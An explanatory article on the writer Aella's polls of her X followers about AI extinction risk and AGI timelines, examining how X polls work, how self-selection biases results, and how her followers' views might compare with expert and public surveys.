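# Aella's polls of her X followers on AI risk and AI timelines

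## Aella, her audience and how a poll on X works

Aella is the pseudonym of an American writer and survey maker who runs the blog *Knowingless* and polls her followers on X (formerly Twitter). Most of her research concerns sex, but she also asks her followers whether artificial intelligence will kill humanity and when it will match people at intellectual work. Her X account had about 255,000 followers in September 2026, and her blog has more than 146,000 subscribers. Her X polls are self-selected, meaning that the respondents are whoever sees the question and chooses to vote, rather than a sample drawn beforehand.

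People who argue about AI risk online often cite a number called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or, on some definitions, permanent loss of human control. A future in which people live on under the rule of machines counts as doom only on the wider definition. People also differ on whether the number covers this century or all time, and whether it assumes that somebody builds very capable AI. Some keep two figures, one from their own reasoning and another that gives weight to everyone who disagrees with them. The magazine Arc reports figures at the pessimistic end for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at 99.5 percent, and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at "above 95 percent".

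AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The exact threshold is subjective. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs as one of its milestones, while other writers require a system that outperforms people at every significant cognitive task.

A person's AI timelines are the dates at which they expect AGI or something like it, and careful forecasters give them as a spread of probabilities. *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that it will take less than one year to get from AI that can do those 90% of jobs to AI that clearly outthinks the best human minds in 90% of fields, a 50% chance that it will take less than four years, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten. A poll on X can't record such a spread because each voter picks only one option. Someone with these odds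 who has to choose between "under five years" and "over five years" will choose the first, and the results will not distinguish them from someone who is certain.

### Long surveys and one-question polls

Aella collects data through polls on X and through long questionnaires, and her critics tend to confuse the two. The questionnaires are her main research tool, and she posts them in many places online. *You don't need a perfectly random sample for useful data, jfc* reports 450,000 respondents for her most recent survey at the time. Her Big Kink Survey takes about 40 minutes to fill in and gives people who finish a "freakiness" score. It had reached 970,000 people by the time she made the answers available for download in *Here's my Big Kink Survey dataset, raw*.

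A long questionnaire lets her check how reliable respondents are. She includes contradictory questions to catch people who click at random, looks at outliers, and asks respondents how honest they have been. She also records which site each respondent came from, so she can compare groups such as Reddit and TikTok users. So far, the sources have differed most in age and gender. Her survey respondents skew white, college-educated and liberal, but anyone working with the data can at least see the skew and try to correct for it.

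Each X poll is only a single question. Aella describes the polls as "loose, top-level broad strokes" that help her find subjects worth studying in depth later. In *The Filler Episode*, a guest post on her blog, Nate (2025) complains about people who believe she does all her studies through Twitter polls. He says the polls are "for fun and for question testing" and that the real data comes from the wider surveys. Neither of them is neutral, but both claim less for the polls than her critics suppose.

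Aella, who calls herself a "data hobbyist", puts some work into her polls. She reposts them after an interval or with different wording. She has also set her followers a series of sums, from extremely easy to slightly hard, to learn which kinds of question attract joke answers. She often puts questions that did well on X into full surveys of people elsewhere, and she reports that the results generally hold up. Most of what she measures is about sex, though, so that record is little evidence of how her followers compare with other people on AI.

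### What happens when someone votes

To make a poll on X, the author writes a question and two to four possible answers of up to 25 characters each, and sets how long voting stays open. Twitter's help page in 2019 gave a range of five minutes to seven days. The poll appears in people's feeds with the number of votes so far and the time remaining underneath. When a reader taps an answer, the percentages appear, with a tick beside the reader's choice, and the reader cannot vote in that poll again. When voting ends, X shows the winning answer in bold and may send voters a notification of the result.

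Questions about AI are hard to fit into four short answers. A poll on when AGI will arrive has to cover every possible year, and "never", with four options. In a poll on extinction, each answer has room for little more than "yes, by 2050", so it can't define what counts as extinction.

X hides a poll's running result from people who have not voted, which keeps them from simply following the crowd but also gives the merely curious a reason to vote. A reader with no opinion can wait up to a week for the result, or tap any answer and see it immediately. Tapping takes almost no effort, and neither the author nor the other voters can see who voted or what they chose.

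The damage is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that a fraction *c* of the voters only want to see the result and tap at random among *k* answers, and that a fraction *p* of the remaining voters sincerely hold some view. The poll will then show that view at

(1 − *c*) × *p* + *c* / *k*

If a poll has four answers and one voter in five taps at random, a view held by 60% of the sincere voters gets 53% of the vote, and a view held by only 2% of them gets 6.6%, more than three times its true share. Random taps pull every answer towards an even split, so unpopular answers gain the most in proportion. The distortion is worse if the insincere voters mostly tap the first answer listed, because that answer then gets nearly all of their votes, and no one can tell from the totals.

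For this reason, many people who run polls on X use one of the four answer slots for "show results" or "just curious". Readers then have to exclude those votes. If 48% choose yes, 32% choose no and 20% choose "show results", the remaining votes split 60 to 40, so quoting the 48% alone understates the yes side. The extra option leaves only three slots for real answers, and it also collects votes from people who have a view that none of the three fits. Curious readers can also still tap "yes" just to see the results.

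Because voting is secret, Aella sees only the totals. She can't see a voter's age or location, or whether they had heard of her before seeing the poll. She also can't link a person's votes across polls. If she runs one poll on when AGI will arrive and another on whether it will kill everyone, she can't tell whether the people with short timelines are also the people with a high p(doom). She could find out with a questionnaire that included both questions. The limit of one vote applies to each account, so a person with three accounts can vote three times.

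### Who sees the question

A poll first reaches those of Aella's followers who happen to be on X at the time. When one of them reposts it, it appears in the feeds of that person's followers, who can vote without visiting her page. A quote post spreads the poll in the same way but adds a comment, which may be favorable or mocking. X also shows popular posts to people who have no connection with the author, and it counts all of these votes in one total.

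"Aella's followers" only roughly describes the people who answer her polls, and the followers themselves are a mixed group. Aella estimates her audience across all platforms at around a million and says people follow her for very different reasons. She also says she knows the demographics of her Twitter followers well, but her essay gives no figures for them.

Followers with ties to the rationalist community matter more than the rest of Aella's audience for questions about AI. This community centers on the forum LessWrong, where the danger from advanced AI has been a leading topic for well over a decade. Aella has belonged to the community since 2015. In 2023 she ran a live polling session at Manifest, a conference on prediction markets. Nate describes her as "something of a celebrity" at Manifest and at two other gatherings held at Lighthaven, the community's regular meeting place in Berkeley.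 Many of her followers are probably at least rationalist-adjacent, meaning that they follow or know people in the community but may not belong to it. Most such people have seen the term p(doom) before and may already have a figure in mind.

Some of her readers dislike her, and they can vote too. Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow*, a scornful local article, calls some of her polls eugenicist. A LessWrong discussion of writers who post only on X, *Why is a significant amount of content by some rationality adjacent people...*, turned into an argument about whether she provokes people on purpose. One commenter argued that, as a professional self-promoter, she knows exactly what she is doing when she professes surprise that people take offence. Another thought her puzzlement was real, and that her following had grown because this real side of her draws so much reaction.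 Either way, posts that annoy people spread further, and a poll that spreads for this reason will attract voters who want to spoil it.

### Her own view of AI risk

Aella thinks AI may well kill everyone. She was writing about the subject on her blog by August 2022, and she discussed it in an April 2026 interview with the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency*, a summary of the interview by the agency Winsome Marketing, reports that she rated her worry at nine out of ten and said she was not saving for retirement. She also compared AI development to nuclear weapons controlled by a few companies whose people have strong personal reasons not to believe in the threat.

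Nine out of ten is a measure of worry, not a p(doom) of 90%. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 20% could reasonably be that worried. The interview does show that regular readers know where she stands before they see the answer options. Some presumably follow her because they agree. Others may choose the answer they think she is hoping for, or the opposite one for fun.

Her main project on the subject is Plz Don't Kill Us, a residency for makers of short videos that she founded with Ronny Fernandez. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, nearly 60 people lived rent-free at Lighthaven through July 2026 on condition that they posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. The videos did not have to be about AI. MIRI paid part of the cost. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, Fernandez, who blogs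 as ratorthodox, wrote that even the good existing material on the danger mostly reaches men in their late twenties and early thirties with a technical background, and that the residency was an attempt to reach everybody else.

The residency also hints at how opinions form among people drawn to Aella. Nearly every participant Transformer's reporter spoke to named her as the reason they had applied. Fernandez said he would encourage anyone who wanted to make videos arguing against taking extinction risk seriously, but the reporter watched hundreds of the residents' videos and found none that did. Living with the organisers for a month is a far stronger influence than following an account on X, but the residents, like her followers, were self-selected.

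### The closed account of 2025

In June 2025 Aella restricted her X account to her existing followers. Nate wrote on 12 June that she did this because she had searched for her own name and found a lot of abuse. His post and the LessWrong discussion both appeared while the account was restricted. How long the restriction lasted is undocumented.

The setting changes who can vote. Only approved followers can see a closed account's posts, and they can't repost them, so her polls reach only people who already follow her. This excludes strangers and most hecklers, whose votes might have diluted those of her regular readers. A poll on AI from those weeks would have had different voters from one the spring before, even if the wording were identical, and that difference alone could change the result.

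Making the account private also limits who can check the polls, because the setting hides old posts as well as new ones. The person who began the LessWrong discussion had been reading her posts without an X account, through a mirror site, and lost access overnight. Later in the discussion, a commenter defending her offered to go through specific examples, but added that he could no longer search for them himself. While the account was private, an outsider who wanted a poll's exact wording or final count had to rely on a follower or a saved copy. This is less of a problem for her long surveys, since anyone can download the raw answers to the largest of them.

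## What she asked about AI, and how the answers compare with other surveys

No published account outside X appears to give the date, wording and result of any poll Aella has run on AI, whether on extinction and p(doom), when AGI will arrive, or whether people have changed their lives because of it. Her followers' beliefs about AI are therefore unknown, as is whether they worry more or less than other people. Several related groups have answered similar questions, and their answers would be a sensible comparison for one of her polls.

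The gap isn't very surprising, because journalists who cover her work on AI have mostly written about the residency and her own fears, and a poll on X drops out of sight within days. A follower's screenshot of the percentages wouldn't be enough for a comparison, which also requires the exact question, every answer option (including any "show results" option), the number of votes and the date.

### Reading a poll with ranges as answers

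X allows at most four answers, so a poll on p(doom) will usually offer ranges. Suppose someone asks "What is the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100?" and gets the following result, which is invented:

| Answer | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 35% |
| 5–20% | 25% |
| 20–50% | 20% |
| Over 50% | 20% |

The median is the answer with half the voters below it and half above. Here it must lie between 5% and 20%, because 35% of voters chose the range below that and 40% chose the ranges above. To narrow it down, a reader can assume that the voters within a range are spread evenly across it. If the range containing the median starts at *L* and is *w* points wide, with *F* percent of the votes below it and *f* percent inside it, then

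median ≈ *L* + *w* × (50 − *F*) / *f*

In the example, this gives 5 + 15 × (50 − 35) / 25, or 14%. The assumption is doubtful because people tend to choose round numbers. If everyone who chose "5–20%" was thinking of 10%, the true median is 10%.

The mean is much harder to estimate. It is about 15% if every voter's real figure is at the bottom of the range they chose, and about 37% if every figure is at the top. Nearly half of that gap comes from the last option, which groups voters at 51% with voters at 99%. Using the middle of each range gives a mean of 26%, but this assumes that voters in the top range average 75%.

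### A poll of another X audience

*Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a better record of a Twitter poll than any available for Aella's AI polls. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk.) The author asked their 124,000 Twitter followers how likely a strong, organized backlash against AI was in the next 20 years. The poll drew 1,203 votes, about 1% of the followers, which the author calls typical. At the same rate, a poll by Aella would now get about 2,500 votes.

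Of those voters, 1,106 chose one of the likelihood options, and about 69% of them put the chance of a backlash above 20%. The other 97 presumably chose an option for people who only wanted to see the results. Including them lowers the share to 63%.

The median voter clearly put the chance of a backlash above 20%, but the post gives only the combined share of votes above that line, so the median could be anything from about one in four to nearly certain. The mean could be anywhere from 14% to 75%. The author had expected a much lower result, and the poll is good evidence that this expectation was wrong about the people who voted.

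The author also describes the audience, based on impressions rather than measurements. Most of the followers seemed to be American, male, college-educated and "somewhat ornery", with politics running from conservative and libertarian to slightly left of center. The author warns against treating the result as representative of anyone else.

The question was also vague. One commenter asked what an anti-AI backlash would look like. The author replied that a movement could make it shameful to do AI research without public consent, much as Black Lives Matter had turned people against police chokeholds. Voters didn't have this explanation, and some may have been thinking of strikes over lost jobs. Expecting a backlash also doesn't mean expecting a disaster, since someone who thinks AI is perfectly safe could still predict that the public will turn against it.

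The author also ran two related polls. In one, with 731 votes, attitudes towards AI researchers were mixed but slightly positive. In the other, with 972 votes, an overwhelming majority said they would not believe AI experts who claimed to have mathematical proofs that AI was safe. If mostly the same followers answered both polls, they distrusted such assurances without being especially hostile to the people offering them.

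Another writer tried to avoid loose wording by running a series of Twitter polls about a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The polls stipulated that the AI wanted to kill everyone and could use only existing technology, in order to find out where people's objections lay. The writer did not consider the results a full success, but the approach does address a weakness of asking a single question about doom. Someone who answers "no" to that question may think that nobody will build such an AI, that it won't be hostile, or that it would be hostile and lose.

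### How likely is a catastrophe?

The closest thing to a survey of the field's leaders comes from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

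The mean is higher than the median because nine of the 59 people put the probability at 70% or more. The organisers asked for a number rather than a range, so they could calculate both figures exactly. None of the 59 would have chosen the lowest option in the invented poll above. The organisers point out that people who work on these risks have mostly already decided that the risks are serious, so the result describes a committed group.

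The question behind that 25% differs from most versions of p(doom) in two ways. First, it doesn't mention AI, so it also covers a nuclear war or a pandemic that ends humanity. One respondent said that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technological advance, such as nuclear war following the collapse of civilization. Second, it covers permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction, and only the wider definitions of p(doom) include that loss of control. Another respondent put extinction alone below 10% but thought disempowerment a significant possibility, so they would seem less worried in a poll that asked only whether AI will kill everyone.

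Attendees meant different things by "disempowerment". One did not count a future in which human preferences still shaped events after today's humans were gone. Another did not count deliberately handing control over to a successor species that shared many human values. Both definitions are narrower than one that includes any future in which machines are in charge.

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a much smaller set of polls also on the EA Forum, asked whether disempowerment counts as doom. About 80% of the 21 people who answered said it does not. Separate questions then covered a catastrophe with mass loss of life and disempowerment, and the median answer was 15% for each. The catastrophe question had only 12 responses, and the last three polls had between five and seven each.

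The author concluded that the median p(doom) was also 15%, since the typical respondent left disempowerment out of the definition. That is a reasonable guess, but it equates doom with a catastrophe that kills a great many people. The author also added the two medians to get a 30% chance of a bad outcome and a 70% chance of a good one, but medians can't be added this way. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 15% chance and disempowerment 60%, a second gives them 30% and 15%, and a third gives both zero. The median for each question is 15%, but the median of the three totals is 45%.

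The choice of experts matters at least as much as the definition. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction between 2023 and 2100. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. This question covered only extinction caused by AI, so it is closer to "will AI kill everyone?" than the Summit's question is. Almost any figure Aella's followers gave would fall within that range, so they could hardly be out of line with "the experts" as a whole.

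Yahoo and the polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,770 American adults in October 2025. Android Central's article on the poll is headlined *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, but its opening says most respondents expect AI to surpass ordinary people and "maybe even one day destroy us all". The difference between "will" and "maybe" is large, because someone with a p(doom) of 5% and someone with a p(doom) of 60% could both agree that AI might destroy humanity one day.

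"One day" also has no deadline, whereas the Summit question covered only the years up to 2100. So the YouGov result isn't evidence that ordinary Americans are more pessimistic than people who work on the problem. It suggests that fear of AI is common well beyond the rationalist community. If a poll of Aella's found that most of her followers thought AI might wipe out humanity, that alone would not set them apart from other Americans.

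### When will AGI arrive?

Surveys about dates have a similar problem, because each defines the milestone differently. The Summit organisers asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The jobs included physical ones, and the automation only had to be possible, even if employers hadn't adopted it. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, from the same series as the doom polls, asked by what year AI would "be able to do intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do".

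The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI used stricter criteria in its questions to 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be fully automated.

| Who answered | What AI has to do | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | Over 90% of 2025 jobs, including physical ones | 2033 |
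| EA Forum readers | Intellectual tasks that experts now do | 2035 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, fully automated | 2116 |

Some of the gap between the Summit's 2033 and the researchers' dates must come from the word "every". A single occupation that machines can't take over is enough to delay full automation, while the Summit's milestone can be met with almost a tenth of all jobs not automated. Wording alone can move a date by decades. The researchers put the automation of every occupation almost 70 years later than machines doing every task, although occupations are made up of tasks. The Summit milestone includes manual work, and several attendees said this had made their dates later. One would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

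The researchers also disagreed far more than the Summit attendees did. The middle half of the researchers' 50% dates for full automation of tasks or occupations ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, while the middle half of the attendees' dates ran from 2031 to 2036. Full automation is a harder target than 90% of jobs, and the researchers answered more than two years earlier, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap this large. A group invited to a meeting on existential risk is bound to contain few people who think AGI is a century away.

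Even a survey that asks for exact years can miss how unsure each person is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. His 50% date alone would not show this 168-year range.

Each EA Forum timeline poll had 21 possible answers, far more than X allows, beginning with single years from 2026 and ending with "later" and "never". The scale still affected the result because the options skipped from 2032 to 2035, and the author estimated that with continuous answers the median would have been about 2034. About 15% of respondents expected AGI by 2030, compared with 22% of the Summit attendees on their own definition. The author also gives LessWrong medians of 2030 for AGI and 2040 for the singularity, the point at which technological change becomes too fast for people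 to follow. EA Forum readers put the singularity at about 2038.

Another question was "By what year do you think the world will get crazy?", meaning disruptive economic growth, unemployment, protests and misinformation. The median answer was 2035, the same as for AGI. The author had expected the disruption to come six years before AGI, partly because economic modeling showed very rapid growth before full automation. Most respondents seem to have thought AGI would cause the disruption.

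A poll on X would hide most of these differences. If Aella offered "before 2030", "2030–2039", "2040 or later" and "never", the medians of the Summit attendees, the EA Forum readers and the LessWrong users would all fall in "2030–2039", while both dates that the AI researchers gave in 2023 would fall in "2040 or later". The poll could show whether her followers were nearer to the people who work on AI risk or to the researchers of 2023, but it couldn't separate LessWrong from the EA Forum.

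The Summit organisers asked the same attendees about both AGI timelines and AI risk. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. Differences in timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, so a poll that found short timelines among Aella's followers would be a poor guide to their p(doom).

### What people would do about it

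A third EA Forum poll in the series is the closest to a question about how AI should change people's lives, although it covered what respondents found acceptable, not what they had done. It had 27 votes on personal conduct. About seven in ten thought it acceptable to work at an AI company. About half of those accepted work on making AI more capable, and the rest accepted only safety work. Around a quarter objected to investing in AI, 15% to paying for it and 7% (two people) to using it at all.

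Respondents were stricter about what society should do. Of 39 votes on policy, 13% were for never building AGI, 26% for some form of pause now and 21% for a pause if a particular event or threshold occurred. Only 5% wanted to speed AI up. The author suspects that wording explains part of the contrast, because the personal question was about what is permissible and the policy question was about what would be best. Asking Aella's followers whether they had stopped saving for retirement, as she has, would be a third kind of question, and their answers would depend on their age and income as well as their view of AI.

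## What a self-selected poll can and cannot show

Even if someone found the wording and result of one of Aella's AI polls, it wouldn't be obvious how much they could learn from it. Aella responds to criticism of her data in general by saying that limited data is better than no data. Some critics think a bad enough sample is worse than none, because it leaves people confident in wrong conclusions.

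### The ten clowns

Aella argues that even a tiny sample that is far from random should change your beliefs a little. In her example, you think it equally likely that most clowns prefer pie or that most prefer anal sex. You post an internet survey for the clowns in your neighborhood, and nine of the ten who answer prefer pie. She says this should raise your confidence that most clowns prefer pie from 50% to perhaps 60%.

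Her reasoning relies on a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Confidence of 60% means odds of 3 to 2, so starting from even odds, she used a ratio of 1.5.

That is a very cautious figure. "Most" is vague, so suppose that 70% of clowns prefer pie in one world and 30% in the other. If you had picked the ten clowns at random, the ratio would be

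(0.7⁹ × 0.3) / (0.3⁹ × 0.7) = (7/3)⁸ ≈ 879

and you could be 99.9% sure of pie. Even one randomly chosen clown who preferred pie would take you to 70%, so Aella is giving her ten volunteers less weight than a single random clown. The size of the discount depends on the assumed worlds, though. If they were split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51, ten random answers would take you only to 58%.

Whether she has discounted enough depends on who chooses to answer. In the next table, the 70% and 30% worlds are the same, but clowns who like pie are more likely to respond.

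| How much likelier pie lovers are to answer | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in pie, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 879 | 99.9% |
| 5 times | 3.7 | 79% |
| 8 times | 1.4 | 58% |
| 10 times | 0.98 | 50% |
| 20 times | 0.45 | 31% |

If pie lovers are ten times as likely to answer, the result is worthless as evidence, because pie should get about 96% of the answers if most people prefer it and 81% if most don't, and nine out of ten fits both about equally well. If pie lovers are twenty times as likely to answer, the result is evidence that most people don't prefer pie, because if most did, you would expect almost nobody to disagree.

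In an argument over Twitter polls, one critic distinguished weak evidence, which shifts people's beliefs slightly toward the truth, from bad evidence, which can shift them away from it. A blogger replied that all evidence is useful to someone who handles it well. The table partly supports both views. A reader who knows how much more likely pie lovers are to vote can always learn from the result, but a reader who assumes they are five times as likely when they are actually twenty times as likely will shift their beliefs in the wrong direction. Nobody has measured how much more likely people worried about AI are to follow Aella and vote in her polls.

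### Her checks and her critics

Aella's checks catch some errors better than others. Repeating a poll would expose a fluke, but if worried people are always more likely to vote, every repeat will have the same bias. Her arithmetic polls reveal joke answers because sums have correct answers. Without a correct answer to check against, a poll on extinction can't distinguish people who pick "certain doom" as a joke from those who believe it.

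She also points out that "Lizardman's constant" is not constant. The phrase refers to the few percent of survey respondents who will agree to almost anything, including that lizard people run the world. *Lizardmen are Not Constant*, a primer on survey data, makes the same point and recommends judging each survey by its own purpose and methods. According to another LessWrong post, *lizards and less wrong jargon a brief critique of convention*, Twitter polls may have a very high rate of random or joking answers.

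Asking the same question elsewhere is a better check, but the people who answer her surveys on other sites are also volunteers. Surveys of the effective altruism community have the same problem. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes this kind of bias as difficult or impossible to correct without a benchmark, such as an election result or a census. For opinions about AI, the nearest thing to a benchmark would be a representative survey that used the same wording.

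One commenter on Aella's essay accused her of listing the limitations of her results when challenged, then leaving them out on podcasts, where she makes general claims about what men and women like. If that is accurate, caveats in an essay don't fix the problem. Teodoro (2025) objects to every survey promoted through social media, including those by professionals and big institutions. He compares them to testing the waters near his home and publishing the results as an assessment of water quality in the United States.

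In early 2026 Aella replied to her critics by comparing her fetish research with 51 leading academic studies. About 80% of those studies also used convenience samples (people who are easy to reach, such as students), and half recruited online. This is a fair answer to anyone who trusts the academic work but dismisses hers for its sampling, though it doesn't make the percentages in either more accurate.

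Aella's handling of the Big Kink Survey suggests that she, too, doubts percentages from self-selected samples. In *Big Kink Survey representative subsample* (Knowing Less, 2026), her notes to the public dataset, she describes the original respondents as heavily skewed towards young, female, liberal and non-cis people. To correct this, she discarded 98.4% of the responses and kept about 15,000 people aged 14 to 32 from Western countries, chosen to match the population on age, gender, politics and a few other traits. She says this sample probably gives more accurate percentages for each trait than the data she normally uses. She can't correct an X poll this way because she doesn't know who voted.

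### What 2,500 votes are worth

A large number of votes doesn't fix the problem. In 2018 the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that breaks a poll's error into three parts:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population that answers. The standard deviation, *σ*, measures how much people's opinions differ, and for a yes-or-no question it is 0.5 when they are evenly split. The correlation between holding the opinion and answering the poll is *ρ*. Random sampling keeps *ρ* very close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people choose whether to answer.

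Suppose that 2,500 of Aella's 250,000 followers vote in a poll on whether AI will kill everyone, so *f* is 1%. If *ρ* is 0.02 and *σ* is 0.5, the error is 0.02 × √99 × 0.5, or about 10 percentage points. A random sample of about 25 people would typically be off by the same amount. The usual margin of error for 2,500 random answers is about 2 points, so quoting it for this poll would greatly understate the error.

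Even a correlation of 0.02 between what followers believe and whether they vote can skew a poll, and a small difference in turnout is enough to produce one. Suppose half of Aella's followers think AI will kill everyone, and 1.2% of that half vote, compared with 0.8% of the other half. The correlation is then 0.02, and "yes" gets 60% of the vote instead of 50%.

The problem grows when someone applies the result to all of the roughly 260 million American adults, because *f* falls to about one in 100,000. To keep the error within 10 points, the correlation would now have to be below about 0.0006. A correlation that small is unlikely, because people select themselves twice, first by following Aella and then by voting. If worried Americans are three times as likely as others to follow her, and worried followers are 1.5 times as likely to vote, then worried Americans are 4.5 times as likely to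 end up in the poll. In that case, a fear shared by only 20% of the public would get 53% of the vote.

In an extreme example from August 2024, about 5.85 million accounts voted in a presidential election poll by Elon Musk, who owns X, and 73% chose Donald Trump over Kamala Harris, while most other polls had the race nearly tied. In *Meng's Big Data Paradox and the Recent Twitter Poll*, Jones (2024) used Meng's identity to calculate a correlation of 0.90. That figure is ten times too high because he used the typical margin of error of a poll, 0.05, for *σ*. The correct value, 0.5, gives a correlation of about 0.09.

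Even 0.09 is very high compared with other surveys. Jones reports correlations of about 0.003 to 0.009 for a huge Facebook survey on Covid in early 2021, which overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 to 20 points. Trump went on to win about half of the national vote, so Musk's poll overestimated his share by more than 20 points, which is about the error that a random sample of five people would typically have.

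### Election polls on Twitter

Musk's followers are an unusual group, but polls by ordinary users have also been far off. *Analyzing Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,753 polls that Twitter users posted before the 2016 and 2020 elections, with about a million votes in total. In 2020 the median poll gave Trump 60%, compared with 43% in conventional polls. Some of the Twitter polls asked who would win instead of whom people supported, which may explain part of the gap.

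The polls with the most votes were the most slanted. Among the top 15% by votes in 2020, the median for Trump was 86%. Polls with more retweets tended to get more votes, and the people who retweeted them leaned Republican, so the researchers think popularity increased the slant. Aella's polls could be slanted in the same way if the people who retweet them tend to fear AI.

The direction of the error casts doubt on Aella's claim that knowing her followers' demographics lets her anticipate selection bias. In one survey that Scarano and colleagues cite, 36% of American social media users were Democrats, compared with 30% of the general public. Someone who knew only this would have expected Twitter polls to favor Joe Biden. The users who engaged with election polls differed from users in general, and the people who vote in a poll on AI may differ just as much from the rest of Aella's followers.

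The polls still contained some information. Those posted by men or by older users favored Trump more than those posted by women or younger users, consistent with the exit polls. The researchers suggest that future work could correct the totals by post-stratification, which weights each group's answers by its share of the population. Wang and colleagues used this method to produce accurate election forecasts from a very unrepresentative set of Xbox users. But the method requires knowing who gave which answer, and Scarano and colleagues had to guess who the voters were from the accounts that retweeted or liked each poll.

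*Election Polls on Social Media*, a companion paper by Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024), estimated that users posted about 130,000 polls on the 2020 election and that these polls drew over 20 million votes. The polls that measured support for the candidates gave Trump 58% on average, but he got 46.8% in the election.

They also tested fake votes by buying 100 from an online shop in each of nine trials, and received at least 120 each time. Twitter included the purchased votes in the public total but left them out of a private count that only the poll's author could see. The researchers then asked 984 authors of election polls for their private counts. Only 22 replied, and 57% of the votes in their polls were missing from the private counts. This doesn't prove that anyone bought the missing votes, because 40% of the votes were also missing in a test poll that the researchers sent only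 to colleagues. People have a much stronger motive to cheat in a poll about an election than in one about AI timelines, so bias in who votes is probably a bigger problem for Aella's polls than fake votes.

### Percentages and comparisons

Scott Alexander, Aella's best-known defender on this subject, points out in *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that professional psychologists mostly study their own undergraduates or people who answer a flyer offering $10, and that nobody has ever run a psychology study on a truly representative sample of the world's population. He concludes that critics can't reject a survey merely because it was on the internet.

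His defence depends on what the survey is for. He calls selection bias "disastrous" for measuring how common something is, such as the share of Americans who own smartphones. He thinks it is often tolerable for testing whether two things are correlated, such as eating bananas and being clever, because a real mechanism will probably work in other groups too. But correlations can still differ between groups. Students at a good college may show no link between family income and obesity, while poorer people are more obese across the United States and thinner across the world.

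This supports Aella's long questionnaires much more than her X polls. The share of her followers who expect AI to kill everyone is the kind of number that Alexander thinks selection ruins. She could still look for a correlation on X, because a poll's four answer options can cover every combination of answers to two yes-or-no questions. Two options could be "AGI by 2035, we die" and "AGI by 2035, we live", with two more for people who expect AGI later. Selection could distort this result too. If people vote because they expect AGI soon or because they expect doom, those who expect neither will be missing, and the correlation between the two beliefs will look weaker than it is, or even reversed.

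The economist Robin Hanson defends Twitter polls in *It's All Data*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He had about 24,700 followers at the time and usually got around a thousand answers. He asks why a sample must represent a nation, a profession or Twitter's users when the question is about human behavior in general. He notes that geologists don't insist on sampling rocks evenly from the whole Earth. He thinks polls are most useful when they put many questions to the same group, because differences between the answers are then less likely to come from differences between the people.

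Readers who replied on Overcoming Bias thought this missed the main complaint. Many of Hanson's polls were on politically sensitive subjects, where the slant of his followers mattered most, and a screenshot of a result can spread without any explanation of who voted. One reader suggested paying a more representative panel to answer the same questions. Hanson answered that once everyone knows about a slant, the results are still valid data about that group. That works for readers who know whose followers voted, but someone who sees only a cropped image of percentages on AI doom wouldn't know that.

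Another commenter noticed that Hanson was defending two projects. Tracking one group requires asking the same question repeatedly, while learning about people in general requires asking questions that someone has also asked a representative sample. Aella would have to choose between the same two projects for her AI polls.

### Using her polls on AI

A single poll of Aella's can't show what percentage of the public holds a view. Correcting the result would require the voters' characteristics and a benchmark, and the benchmark would answer the question better. At most, a very surprising result could be a reason to pay for a proper survey.

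Estimating a percentage for her followers is less hopeless, but the estimate is still weak. In April 2016 the radio program Science Friday asked its Twitter followers whether they could curl their tongues, and 81% of the voters said they could. Most of the experts it consulted thought the sample was probably unrepresentative even of the program's own followers. People have much more reason to seek out a question about the end of humanity than one about tongues. If 1% of Aella's followers vote, even a unanimous result shows only what that 1% chose.

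Self-selected polls are more promising for tracking changes over time. In Aella's best example, she repeatedly asked her followers, starting in early 2020, how severe they thought the Covid pandemic would be, and their answers grew steadily more pessimistic over the months. She argues that this probably reflected a real increase in worry, since trolls and people tapping at random wouldn't produce a steady rise. She is probably right, since the virus was spreading and much of the world was growing more alarmed, but her essay doesn't give the polls' wording or percentages.

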